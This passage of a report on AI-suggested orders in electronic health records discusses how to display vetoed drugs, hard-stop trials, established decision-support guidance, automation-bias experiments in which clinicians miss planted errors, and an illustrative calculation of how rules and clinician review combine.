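| Warn on selection | The drug in its usual place, and a warning if the doctor selects it |

A hidden order takes up none of the doctor's attention and can't be selected by accident. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) offers some support for hiding blocked orders. It found that withholding unreliable predictions could improve the joint performance of clinicians and AI on two emergency department tasks, but the clinicians were simulated and followed simple rules. In one version, they always accepted the AI's prediction for patients who were elderly or had other signs of high risk, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. Real doctors may be better at rejecting bad predictions, which would leave less to gain from hiding them.

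Research on unnecessary care suggests that changing the lists clinicians order from can work about as well as adding an alert. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a December 2025 review of primary care, found favourable results in 5 of 13 studies of order sets and preference lists, and in 12 of 28 studies of alerts.

If the software hides a blocked order, the doctor cannot tell it from one the software never considered. This matters most when the doctor has asked for the drug aloud. If the doctor says "I'll start you on Bactrim" and the order disappears without notice, the doctor may assume it is in the cart with the others, and the patient could go home with no antibiotic.

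Listing the order as blocked avoids that misunderstanding and lets the doctor catch a faulty rule. A doctor who reads "not suggested: penicillin allergy" may know that the patient took amoxicillin last month without a reaction, and can correct the record. The hospital could also count how often doctors dispute each rule's blocks, which would make faulty rules easier to find.

Showing blocked suggestions can clutter the screen. The rules vetoed four of the seven candidates in the example, and a search that retrieves 50 or 100 could produce a long list of drugs that nobody wanted. Grouping the blocked drugs under one reason, such as "penicillins not suggested: anaphylaxis after amoxicillin", can shorten the list.

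Moving the order down with a flag makes the most sense when the rule cannot settle the question. With ciprofloxacin and warfarin, for example, the doctor is better placed to judge whether monitoring the patient's clotting is practical. On a short list, however, moving an order down can easily have the same effect as blocking it. Ciprofloxacin took the last of the three places in the example, so one more compatible candidate would have pushed both the drug and its flag off the screen. A line such as "1 more option, with a caution" would let the doctor still find it.

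A warning on selection appears only when the doctor is about to choose the drug, so a doctor who ignores the suggestion never sees it. This type of warning also has the most research behind it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that interruptive alerts, which require a response, improved prescribing in 8 of 12 randomised trials. Passive alerts, which require no response, improved prescribing in all four studies that used them alone, but none of those studies was randomised. The review also found that most of the studies were of poor quality and that their descriptions of the alerts were often too brief to show which design features mattered.

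The results varied with the type of rule. Allergy alerts improved prescribing in all four studies that measured them separately, formulary alerts in eight of nine, and interaction alerts in only five of ten. A type of alert that improves prescribing in studies can still have very high override rates in daily use, as allergy warnings did in Alabama.

### When a near hard stop delayed treatment

A trial that began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals tested a strict rule for the same pair of drugs, warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to a near hard stop or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*).

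The near hard stop was a window with the message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". To get the order through, a clinician had to either phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

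The alert worked much better than the phone calls. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts. In the phone-call group, they did not reorder it after 13.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end. The 55 clinicians who triggered the alert saw it only three or four times each on average, so repetition of this alert is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

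The alerts in that group involved 52 patients, and four of them had their treatment delayed or omitted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial early. The board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group.

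Strom and Schinnar conclude that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had checked how many patients who received both drugs later bled. Strom told HCPLive that hard stops should be reserved for cases with no alternative, such as an order to give a pregnant woman isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

Later evidence is similarly mixed. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of hard stops in *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems*. Hard stops worked better than soft stops, which clinicians can dismiss themselves, in three of the four studies that compared them. Eleven studies reported unintended consequences, including delays in care and clinicians avoiding the blocked process.

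Hiding a suggestion is milder than a hard stop, because the doctor can still search for the drug and order it. But it is riskier in one way, because nothing prompts the doctor to consider exceptions, such as a critically ill patient on warfarin who needs trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to prevent pneumonia. The Pennsylvania alert at least showed clinicians that the order was blocked and whom to phone.

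None of these studies compared the four treatments directly, so the choice rests partly on judgment. A reasonable policy would always show an order that the doctor asked for aloud, with the reason for any block and a way to challenge it. The software could hide an order it had only inferred if the rule justified a veto, and otherwise flag the order and move it down the list. It would still need to show warnings on selection for conflicts that arise after the list appears, such as an interaction with a drug just added to the cart.

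### What each suggestion should show

A longer list includes more of the right orders but takes longer to read. Extending JEDA's list from five candidates to 20 included the signed order in another 25% of cases, an average gain of less than two percentage points per extra entry. A screen could show about five suggestions and put the rest behind a "show more" button. Kumar and colleagues found that Stanford's physicians, who had up to 20 suggestions on the screen, had to sift through about as many irrelevant options as in an ordinary search.

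Labels can influence the doctor too. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians made treatment decisions with different kinds of AI information on the screen. They most often used it to confirm a plan they already had, and only occasionally adopted the AI's plan when they had none. One participant who had decided against giving fluids felt reassured to see that most clinicians had done the same. A heading such as "Common Orders" could similarly reassure a doctor, even when the common order is wrong for the patient.

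Similar names can lead a doctor to select the wrong drug. Two of Garabedian and colleagues' scenarios used pairs that clinicians often confuse, including hydroxyzine, which treats itching, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. Such mix-ups occurred in one of 128 orders with the prototype and three of 128 with the commercial systems, too few to show a real difference. Starting from the problem should help in principle, because a list of treatments for itching should not include hydralazine. It would not prevent confusion between an MRI with contrast and one without, so the screen should show that difference first, for example "WITH contrast: MRI knee".

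The screen should show the dose, route and frequency before the doctor selects a drug. HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026) reports that Oracle's software proposes dosages as well as drugs, but CAREAgent was far more likely to get a drug's name right than its dose. A line that reads only "furosemide" would hide the details most likely to be wrong, including whether the order is for tablets or an injection.

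Prefilling those details is different from *preselecting* the order. On Garabedian and colleagues' screen, the clinician still had to choose the drug before the dose appeared, and then confirm the finished order. If a suggestion appears with its box ticked, the clinician has to untick it to stop the order. People often leave defaults alone, as the misclassified intolerances at the South Australian hospitals suggest. Drugs should therefore start unticked, though an unwanted blood test may do little harm.

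The screen can also show the words that led to a suggestion and who said them. A doctor can quickly check a label such as "Suggested because you said: let's get an X-ray of that chest". If the source is "my wife takes sertraline", the doctor can see that the drug is not the patient's. For an inferred order, the quotation also shows how far the suggestion goes beyond what anyone said. But an accurate quotation does not make the order appropriate, so the screen should show beside it the patient facts that the rules used.

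### Showing what is missing

Doctors may take an unmarked suggestion to mean that the software has checked it and found no problem. If the patient has no kidney test on file, that impression is false, and displaying the drug in green would reinforce it. The screen should show "kidney function unknown: no test on file" and offer the test as an order. If there is a result, the screen should include the date, as in "eGFR 72, 14 months ago", so the doctor can see how old it is.

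Omitted orders are harder to display because the software has no record of what it missed. Instead, it can show the doctor questions about likely gaps. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) includes a test case with 20% of the content dropped, in which the first draft listed only an echocardiogram and the blood pressure drug lisinopril. Follow-up questions, including one about laboratory orders for a raised hemoglobin A1c, recovered an A1c test, a follow-up visit and a change in the dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

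The software asked five questions, and the last two added nothing. Questions can therefore cause fatigue, as warnings do, especially if they interrupt the consultation. A hospital could limit them to one or two at the end of the visit, when the doctor reviews the cart, and ask first about the gaps that could do the most harm.

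## What does established guidance on decision support ask for?

Most of the established advice on decision support predates AI-suggested orders. In their guidance on deploying JEDA, Singh and colleagues rely on a single article, "Ten Commandments for Effective Clinical Decision Support", which David Bates and colleagues published in 2003. Bates's team based the commandments on its experience of building decision support at one organisation, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which developed much of its own software. Nobody had tested the commandments together in a trial.

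### The Ten Commandments

Cardiovascular Business' *Clinical Decision Support* reprints the list, which in paraphrase runs as follows.

1. Put speed before everything else.
2. Anticipate what clinicians need and deliver it in real time.
3. Fit into their workflow.
4. Pay attention to small details of design, which can make a big difference.
5. Expect physicians to resist strongly when the software tries to stop them.
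6. Offer a change of direction, which they accept more easily.
7. Keep interventions simple.
8. Ask for more information only when the system really needs it.
9. Monitor the effects, collect feedback and respond to it.
10. Maintain the medical knowledge that the system uses.

In a later talk reported in HealthExec's *HCLF*, Bates said that if a system is slow, "nothing else really matters", because clinicians won't pay attention to it. JEDA's search does well on speed because it takes milliseconds, but OG-Rank's written rankings don't, because each takes almost nine seconds. A better list doesn't help a doctor if it arrives after they have searched for a chest X-ray and signed the order.

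The delay matters less if the software prepares the list while the doctor and patient are still talking. A hospital could show the fast ranking immediately and replace it with the written one only if the doctor has not yet opened the list.

Suggestions also fit the advice on workflow, because they appear where doctors already write orders, and doctors can ignore them without dismissing a pop-up.

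The fifth and sixth commandments favour redirecting clinicians over stopping them. The 2003 article gives the example of ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug that clinicians could prescribe in three or four doses a day, and the hospital steered them toward three. In the next four weeks, 75.3% of ondansetron orders were for three doses a day and 13.7% were for four, Cardiovascular Business reports, and the change saved about $250,000 in the first year. This redirection was easy because patients still got the same drug. Persuading a doctor to choose a different antibiotic is likely to be harder.

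A list of suggestions can redirect a doctor before any conflict arises, as the suggestion of fosfomycin did in the urinary infection example. But if the rules exclude every drug on the list, the software has no alternative to offer and could suggest calling the pharmacist instead.

The eighth commandment is about requests for extra information. Clinicians are less likely to follow a guideline if the software requests more data, according to a profile of Brigham and Women's Hospital by ONC, the US government's health information technology office. Listening software can pick up facts from the conversation without anyone typing them, but designers may still be tempted to add questions when facts are missing. The software should ask only when the answer could change the list. If a patient's allergy list is blank, for example, a question about penicillin is worthwhile when the model has suggested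 amoxicillin, but not when it has suggested only an A1c test.

AI suggestions take more maintenance than the Brigham's rules did, because the hospital has to maintain the rules, the model and the order catalogue together. JEDA converts the catalogue into vectors in advance. If the laboratory adds a new test and nobody converts it, JEDA can't suggest that test, even if the doctor clearly asks for it.

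### The five rights

Another widely used framework sets out five "rights" for decision support, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*: the right information, recipient, format, channel and timing.

Suppose the software suggests a potassium test for the heart failure patient who is starting furosemide. The right information includes the date and result of his last potassium test. The right person is the doctor who will sign the furosemide order, and the right format is a draft order the doctor can accept or edit. Order entry is a better channel than email, and the suggestion should arrive before the doctor signs the cart.

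The framework is useful for finding design faults, but it does not include a way to check whether the information is correct. A suggestion for furosemide at twice the intended dose could reach the right doctor in a convenient format at the right time, which would make the incorrect order easier to sign.

*The GUIDES checklist* covers more topics, with 16 factors in four groups: the context in which decision support could succeed, the content of the advice, the system that delivers it, and its introduction into practice. A hospital team rates statements about each factor from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Its developers used a literature review, consultation and pilot testing, so it has a broader basis than the Brigham's experience alone.

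### The SAFER guide on order entry

The most detailed official advice comes from the SAFER (Safety Assurance Factors for EHR Resilience) guides, eight self-assessments that hospitals and clinics use to find safety problems in their electronic records. One of them, ONC's *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), recommends eight practices. For each practice, the organisation rates its progress on a five-point scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented".

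ONC also rates the evidence for each practice and lists ways to carry it out. The table quotes the advice closest to the allergy and medication rules. In the quotations, CDS means clinical decision support.

| Subject | ONC's wording | Evidence for the wider practice | Use with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies | "Allergies to medications, contrast agents, and latex are entered and updated as structured data" | Medium | Add an allergy mentioned aloud to the coded list before the rules run |
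| Interactions | "Interaction checking occurs for all active medications when a new allergy is entered" | Strong | Check the drugs in the cart again too |
| Duplicates | "The display of brand and generic drug names is standardized" | Medium | Show Lasix and furosemide under one name everywhere |
| Overrides | "CDS alert overrides are classified and analyzed to identify potential improvements" | Strong | Also count the vetoed drugs that clinicians search for and order anyway |

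ONC's allergy advice addresses the free-text entries that Foreman and colleagues found in South Australia. It recommends training staff to avoid the "other" category and regularly reviewing what they have typed there. It also recommends recording a coded reaction, along with its type and severity. A rule needs these details to veto a drug after anaphylaxis but only flag it after nausea.

The advice on duplicates is much more limited. Standard names help a doctor notice that a patient already takes furosemide, but not that a colleague ordered an A1c last week. A hospital would have to write its own rule for repeated tests, including how soon a repeat is reasonable.

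Several other recommendations also suit AI suggestions. ONC advises hospitals to look at what clinicians order after using an order set, because these additions may reveal missing items. The same check could find omissions in a suggestion list. If doctors repeatedly accept furosemide and then search for a potassium test, the software should probably suggest the two together. ONC also recommends showing the patient's age, weight, allergies and pregnancy status during ordering, and using capital letters to distinguish similar drug names, as in hydrALAZINE and hydrOXYzine.

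Only two items in the order entry guide mention AI. ONC recommends explaining an AI model's calculations alongside its recommendations, and annually testing AI used for medication ordering. Both items belong to practices with a "strong" evidence rating, but the guide cites only one study of explainable AI in neurology to support the explanations and one literature review of AI in pharmacy to support the annual testing.

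Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older and disabled people, requires some hospitals and clinicians to attest that they have assessed themselves with the guides. ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025) lists these as hospitals in the Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program, including small rural "critical access" hospitals, and clinicians in the Merit-based Incentive Payment System. When ONC released the 2025 editions, the reporting measures still used the 2016 versions. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has since adopted the 2025 editions for reporting from 2026.

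A hospital can truthfully attest to completing the assessment even if it rated its allergy records "not implemented", so an attestation does not show that an organisation follows every recommendation. ONC describes the guides as informational and cautions that following them does not guarantee compliance with any law.

### What the trials support

Trials of decision support back some of this advice and complicate the rest. *Determinants of Success for Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Niès, Colombet and colleagues, 2006) reviewed published trials of systems built into order entry. These systems seemed to succeed more often when they offered advice without waiting for a request and took their data automatically from the record. Both findings favour AI suggestions, and the second supports the commandment about asking for little extra information.

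*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* reports an analysis of 162 randomised trials, in which advice presented inside charting or order entry systems was less likely to succeed than advice delivered in other ways. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance to fit decision support into the workflow. One possible explanation is that order entry is already crowded with warnings, so clinicians pay less attention to anything new there. AI suggestions also appear in order entry, so they may get less attention for the same reason.

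Decision support systems had about 11 times the odds of success when clinicians had to give a reason for overriding advice. The confidence interval runs from about 2 to 64, so the true effect could be far smaller. Having to give a reason also slows doctors down, and those in the Alabama study often chose a meaningless one. Requiring a reason for every ignored suggestion would be tedious, but a hospital could reasonably require one when a doctor orders a drug the rules have vetoed.

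The analysis also found that systems had about four times the odds of success when their own developers evaluated them (interval 1.7 to 11.4). Developers may run their systems better than others do, or judge them more generously. Either way, a hospital should be cautious about the Brigham's lessons and Oracle Health's results, because both come from teams that assessed their own work.

These results come from comparing whole trials that differed in many ways, so they can't show that any one feature caused success or failure. They also predate current language models. They are stronger evidence for testing a design locally than for any particular design.

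### Newer guidance on AI

The newer documents cover the model itself in more detail. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a summary from an AHRQ-funded collaborative, does not represent the agency's official position. It warns that AI can produce false information and that clinicians may accept it because it comes from AI. It recommends precautions such as explainable output, training for clinicians and patients, regular monitoring and testing, and standard measures for comparing settings.

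The summary counts rule-based systems as a type of predictive AI. By that definition, a rule that vetoes penicillins is also AI, so the advice on regular testing applies to the rules as much as to JEDA. Testing the rules is sensible because a mistyped kidney-function limit can affect more patients than an occasional bad suggestion from the model.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. It covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, bias, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance is about AI in general and does not explain how to check an order. Its advice on reporting could still be valuable for suggested orders, because a fault in a vendor's model may affect every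 hospital that uses it. If one hospital reported that the software kept suggesting furosemide injections instead of tablets, others could check for the same mistake.

In *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Dullabh, Zott and colleagues (2026) call for independent testing, periodic checks for declining performance, and policies that base the use of generative AI on risk. Under a risk-based policy, a hospital could accept inferred suggestions for routine blood tests but limit chemotherapy suggestions to what the doctor has explicitly requested.

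Dullabh and colleagues reviewed four reports from the AHRQ collaborative and 53 peer-reviewed sources, then consulted a 20-member committee. The result is informed opinion, mostly about tools that involve patients directly. Prashila Dullabh also helped to prepare the AHRQ summary, and her co-author Dean Sittig was a primary author of the SAFER guides. All three documents agree that regular testing is needed, but because their contributors overlap, this agreement is weaker support than it would be from three separate groups.

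### What the older advice leaves out

The Brigham's rules worked from coded orders, so their output did not depend on how the doctor phrased a request, whereas a model's output can change with the wording. Singh and colleagues trained one version of JEDA only on direct commands. It ranked the signed order first for 27.9% of commands but only 12.2% of queries made up of passages from the conversation. Training on all four kinds of query narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

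A hospital therefore needs more than one test patient and one request to test a suggestion. It needs to express the same order in several ways, such as "get a chest X-ray", "let's have a look at that chest" and a complaint about a worsening cough. ONC and the AHRQ collaborative recommend testing, but neither recommends varying the wording. The independent testing that Dullabh and colleagues propose could include varied wording.

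When a vendor retrains a model, any suggestion could change, so the hospital can't tell in advance which orders to recheck, as it can when a pharmacist edits a kidney limit in a rule. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, changing the training constant τ from 0.05 to 0.01 reduced the share of signed orders ranked first from 28% to 23.9%. The share ranked in the first 20 barely changed, from 91% to 90.2%, so a hospital that checked only the first 20 would have missed the decline in first-place rankings.

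ONC's advice partly covers this problem. It recommends testing both new and existing decision support rules in the live system after any related change and after major software upgrades. Testing the model this way would be far more useful than an annual test alone, since a vendor might update it several times a year, but it works only if the vendor tells the hospital about each update. Dullabh and colleagues also recommend periodic reassessment to catch drift, a gradual loss of accuracy that can happen when patients or practice change but the model does not.

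ONC's examples of how to explain a model are decision trees, template text and lists of the most important factors, which suit models that calculate a risk from a fixed set of facts. Explaining a language model's suggestions is harder because the model writes its own reasons, which can be fluent but wrong. For example, it might justify a drug with "kidney function is normal" when the patient has no kidney test on file.

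The AHRQ collaborative recommends explainable output and warns about false output, but does not explain how a clinician should check an explanation that may be false. Dullabh and colleagues cite emerging evidence that patients mistake a confident tone for accuracy. This may not apply equally to doctors, who have the knowledge to question a poor reason but often little time to do so. Template text from the fixed rules is safer because it reports the fact that triggered the rule. A note such as "not suggested: patient takes warfarin" can be wrong only if the rule or the record is wrong.

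The older guidance also offers little help with doctors who trust the software too much. Bates and colleagues were trying to get busy clinicians to notice good advice and act on it. Speed, convenience and simple screens make good and bad advice equally easier to accept. A system could follow the Ten Commandments closely and have a high acceptance rate because doctors had stopped checking its suggestions.

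The AHRQ collaborative names automation bias as a risk and recommends education, but offers no evidence that education prevents it. Dullabh and colleagues describe a study in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some containing errors. More than half of the physicians failed to find and correct every error, and 35% to 45% sent erroneous drafts without edits. Dullabh and colleagues conclude that hospitals need safeguards beyond physician oversight. Veto rules could be one such safeguard for the hazards they cover, but the study involved messages rather than orders and did not test rules.

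## Does a clinician's confirmation catch a wrong suggestion?

Singh and colleagues require a licensed clinician to confirm every recommendation. For a laboratory test, this confirmation may be the last expert check before the order takes effect. It can stop a wrong order only if the clinician notices the error, has the information and time to judge it, and is free to refuse the order.

Which of these is hardest depends on the error. If the software suggests a furosemide injection when the doctor wanted tablets, the hard part is noticing one word on the screen, because a doctor who notices it will know what to do. If the software infers an order for a chest X-ray, the doctor can hardly miss the suggestion, but may need to listen to the chest again or look up last month's scan to judge it.

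Clinicians can easily lose the time for such checks. HealthDay (2026) reports that Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, spends time correcting AI-written notes and worries that managers will book more patients because they expect the software to save time. Kaiser says it does not require clinicians to use AI. Boyer's complaint is about notes, but if a hospital booked more patients because ordering had become faster, clinicians would have less time to check the orders.

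Rejecting an AI suggestion can also mean more work and legal risk for a clinician than accepting it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but an AI tool flags the cyst as highly suspicious. Overriding the tool means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and risking legal liability if the tool turns out to be right. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Suggested orders may create the same pressure to accept, because the hospital's log would show that the doctor passed over a test the software suggested.

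### Accepting a wrong order, overlooking a missing one

Automation bias can lead a clinician to accept a wrong suggestion or to overlook something the software did not flag, such as a missing potassium test. A confirmation step does little to catch missing orders, because it draws attention to the orders on the screen.

Wrong acceptance is the easier of these to measure. Researchers can record a clinician's decision, show the software's advice, and count how often a correct decision becomes a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes this method and cites a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. The meta-analysis covered tasks as different as reading heart tracings and giving drugs, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on any one of them.

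### Planted errors in electronic prescribing

The experiment that most closely resembles confirming a list of suggested orders is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017). In it, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees received nine patient histories, each with a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe in a simulated ordering system. Every list included one drug that was too dangerous to prescribe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine prescribing errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

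Each student worked through three histories without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with faulty ones. In the faulty cases, the system did not flag the dangerous drug and wrongly flagged a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the system's built-in drug reference.

| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out a safe drug |
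|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors, but students made more errors with faulty alerts than with no alerts at all. When the system failed to flag a dangerous drug, they missed it far more often than they did without alerts. They also followed false alerts in nearly two-thirds of cases, although the drug reference was one click away. Students who ignored correct alerts often justified the order by naming the illness the drug was meant to treat or saying that the patient already took it.

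A filtered list puts a doctor in a similar position whenever a rule fails, because a dangerous order appears without a warning. The results without alerts are just as relevant to AI suggestions, because the students knew that no software was checking their ready-made list of drugs and still missed about half of the dangerous ones.

Interruptions and longer histories made no measurable difference to automation bias, although the longer histories may not have been hard enough to reveal a difference. Only seven of the students had training in electronic prescribing. Experienced doctors would probably catch more errors unaided, but the experiment cannot show whether their detection would fall as sharply when an alert failed.

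### Faulty advice from language models

Much of the newer research uses language models, but it mostly tests tasks other than ordering. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

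About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Reviewers who did not know which advice each physician had received gave average scores of 84.9% to the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% to the group with planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That average includes the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice.

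*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which detection was much lower. Junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. Detection was no better when the stakes were higher. Dullabh and colleagues describe a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) of AI-drafted patient messages. That study is closer to ordinary clinic work, and many physicians missed errors in it too.

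Wrong advice can also change how doctors treat patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system classified patients by their sensitivity to a drug, and physicians decided how many doses to give them. Most physicians gave more doses to patients the system had wrongly labelled highly sensitive, whatever they thought of AI in general or of this system's reliability. They also judged the drug more effective in those patients, so their experience with it did not correct the mistake.

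Distrust alone may not protect patients either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones.

### Doctors who refused unsafe doses

Intensive care doctors did much better in an experiment on drug doses. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 of them in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw doses that supposedly came from an AI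 system, and could then revise the choice.

Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses if a machine were about to give them, or 92% including the cases in which a doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The nurse then followed a script to argue for some of the unsafe doses, and changed the doctors' minds only 5% of the time. The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses, which suggests that some of their caution was not specific to the errors.

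Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extremely high or low, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the result. The doctors were under no time pressure and had already chosen their own doses. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively on patients. Few of these conditions hold in a busy clinic, and many wrong orders look ordinary. If a doctor wanted 40 milligrams of furosemide and the software suggests 80, the suggestion doesn't look alarming, because doctors prescribe both doses.

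Wrong suggestions that look plausible can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating they believed came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

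| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right after an incorrect suggestion. Reading an image is very different from signing an order, though both involve judging a finished answer that someone else has supplied.

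Festor and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of 19 doctors. The doctors looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, but did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more than usual. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with their own judgment. This works when a dose is obviously wrong, but an order that is unsafe because of an old allergy or a recent kidney test may look normal until the doctor opens the chart.

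### The argument over vigilance

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that clinicians' vigilance is too unreliable to keep medical AI safe, and suggest ways to design systems that support it. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this recommendation rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and reliably catch the errors of complex software at the same time, and that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

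The main reply is that clinicians know things that aren't in any record. The doctor in the Davis study knew that nobody had planned to start aspirin for ankle pain, which no rule could have detected. A doctor may also remember that the patient reacted badly to a drug years ago at another hospital, or see that the patient is too confused to manage a complicated prescription at home.

Doctors find errors when they look for them. In a Stanford pilot, physicians giving safety feedback on 100 AI-written summaries of hospital stays flagged omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The researchers concluded that physicians could identify the omissions during review and that the omissions did not change immediate treatment. But the figures leave out any errors the physicians missed.

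Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that in a study at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of AI-generated summaries than of physician-written ones. Attending physicians, the senior doctors in charge, flagged more inaccuracies in the notes that had started with AI, which suggests that a first reviewer can miss errors.

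Both sides can be right, because the reply shows that some errors need a clinician to catch them, and the experiments show that clinicians often miss them. A doctor may be the only person who can tell that an order was never intended, and still sign it at the end of a long clinic. The two sides disagree in practice about how much protection a hospital should assume a signature gives. Based on the evidence from planted errors, a hospital should assume only modest protection, especially against plausible mistakes that take some effort to verify.

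### What the layers achieve together

Suppose that 1% of a model's suggestions are unsafe for the patient, that rules catch 90% of those, and that clinicians catch 60% of the rest. These figures are illustrative. For 10,000 suggestions,

unsafe orders signed = 10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.60) = 4

The model makes 100 unsafe suggestions, the rules remove 90 of them, and the clinicians reject six of the remaining ten and sign four. Without the rules, equally careful clinicians would sign 40 of the 100.

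The 60% must be the share that clinicians catch of the errors the rules missed, which may be the hardest to catch. Suppose five of the ten got through because an allergy was missing from the record. A clinician who checks the same record will not find the allergy either, and can catch the error only by remembering the allergy or asking the patient. If clinicians catch one of those five and three of the others, they sign six unsafe orders instead of four.

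Clinicians may also check suggestions less carefully because they trust the filter. With the rules in place, only ten of the 9,910 suggestions they see are unsafe, or about one in 990. A doctor who gets 20 suggestions a day would see an unsafe one about once every ten working weeks. AHRQ warns that when AI rarely makes errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. Planted errors were far more common in the experiments, with one on every list that Lyell and colleagues used, so clinicians could well catch a smaller share of errors in daily work.

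The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much less carefully clinicians might check orders if they trusted a filter. Students caught 50.9% of the dangerous drugs when they knew there were no alerts, but only 22.2% when the alerts failed, a relative fall of 56%. With a similar fall, the clinicians would catch about 26% of unsafe orders instead of 60%, and would sign about seven instead of four. If they stopped checking altogether, they would sign ten, still fewer than the 40 without rules.

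That is reassuring only for hazards the rules cover. Suppose another 1% of suggestions are wrong in ways no rule can detect, such as a drug nobody intended or 80 milligrams instead of 40. The table shows how many wrong orders clinicians would sign per 10,000 suggestions.

| Safeguards | Hazards the rules cover | Errors no rule covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules, clinicians catch 60% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
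| Rules, clinicians catch 60% | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| Rules, clinicians catch 26% | 7 | 74 | 81 |
| Rules, clinicians catch nothing | 10 | 100 | 110 |

If clinicians relax as much as the students did, the total is slightly higher than with no rules. The rules might still reduce harm, because an anaphylactic reaction is much worse than an unnecessary blood test and they count equally in the table.

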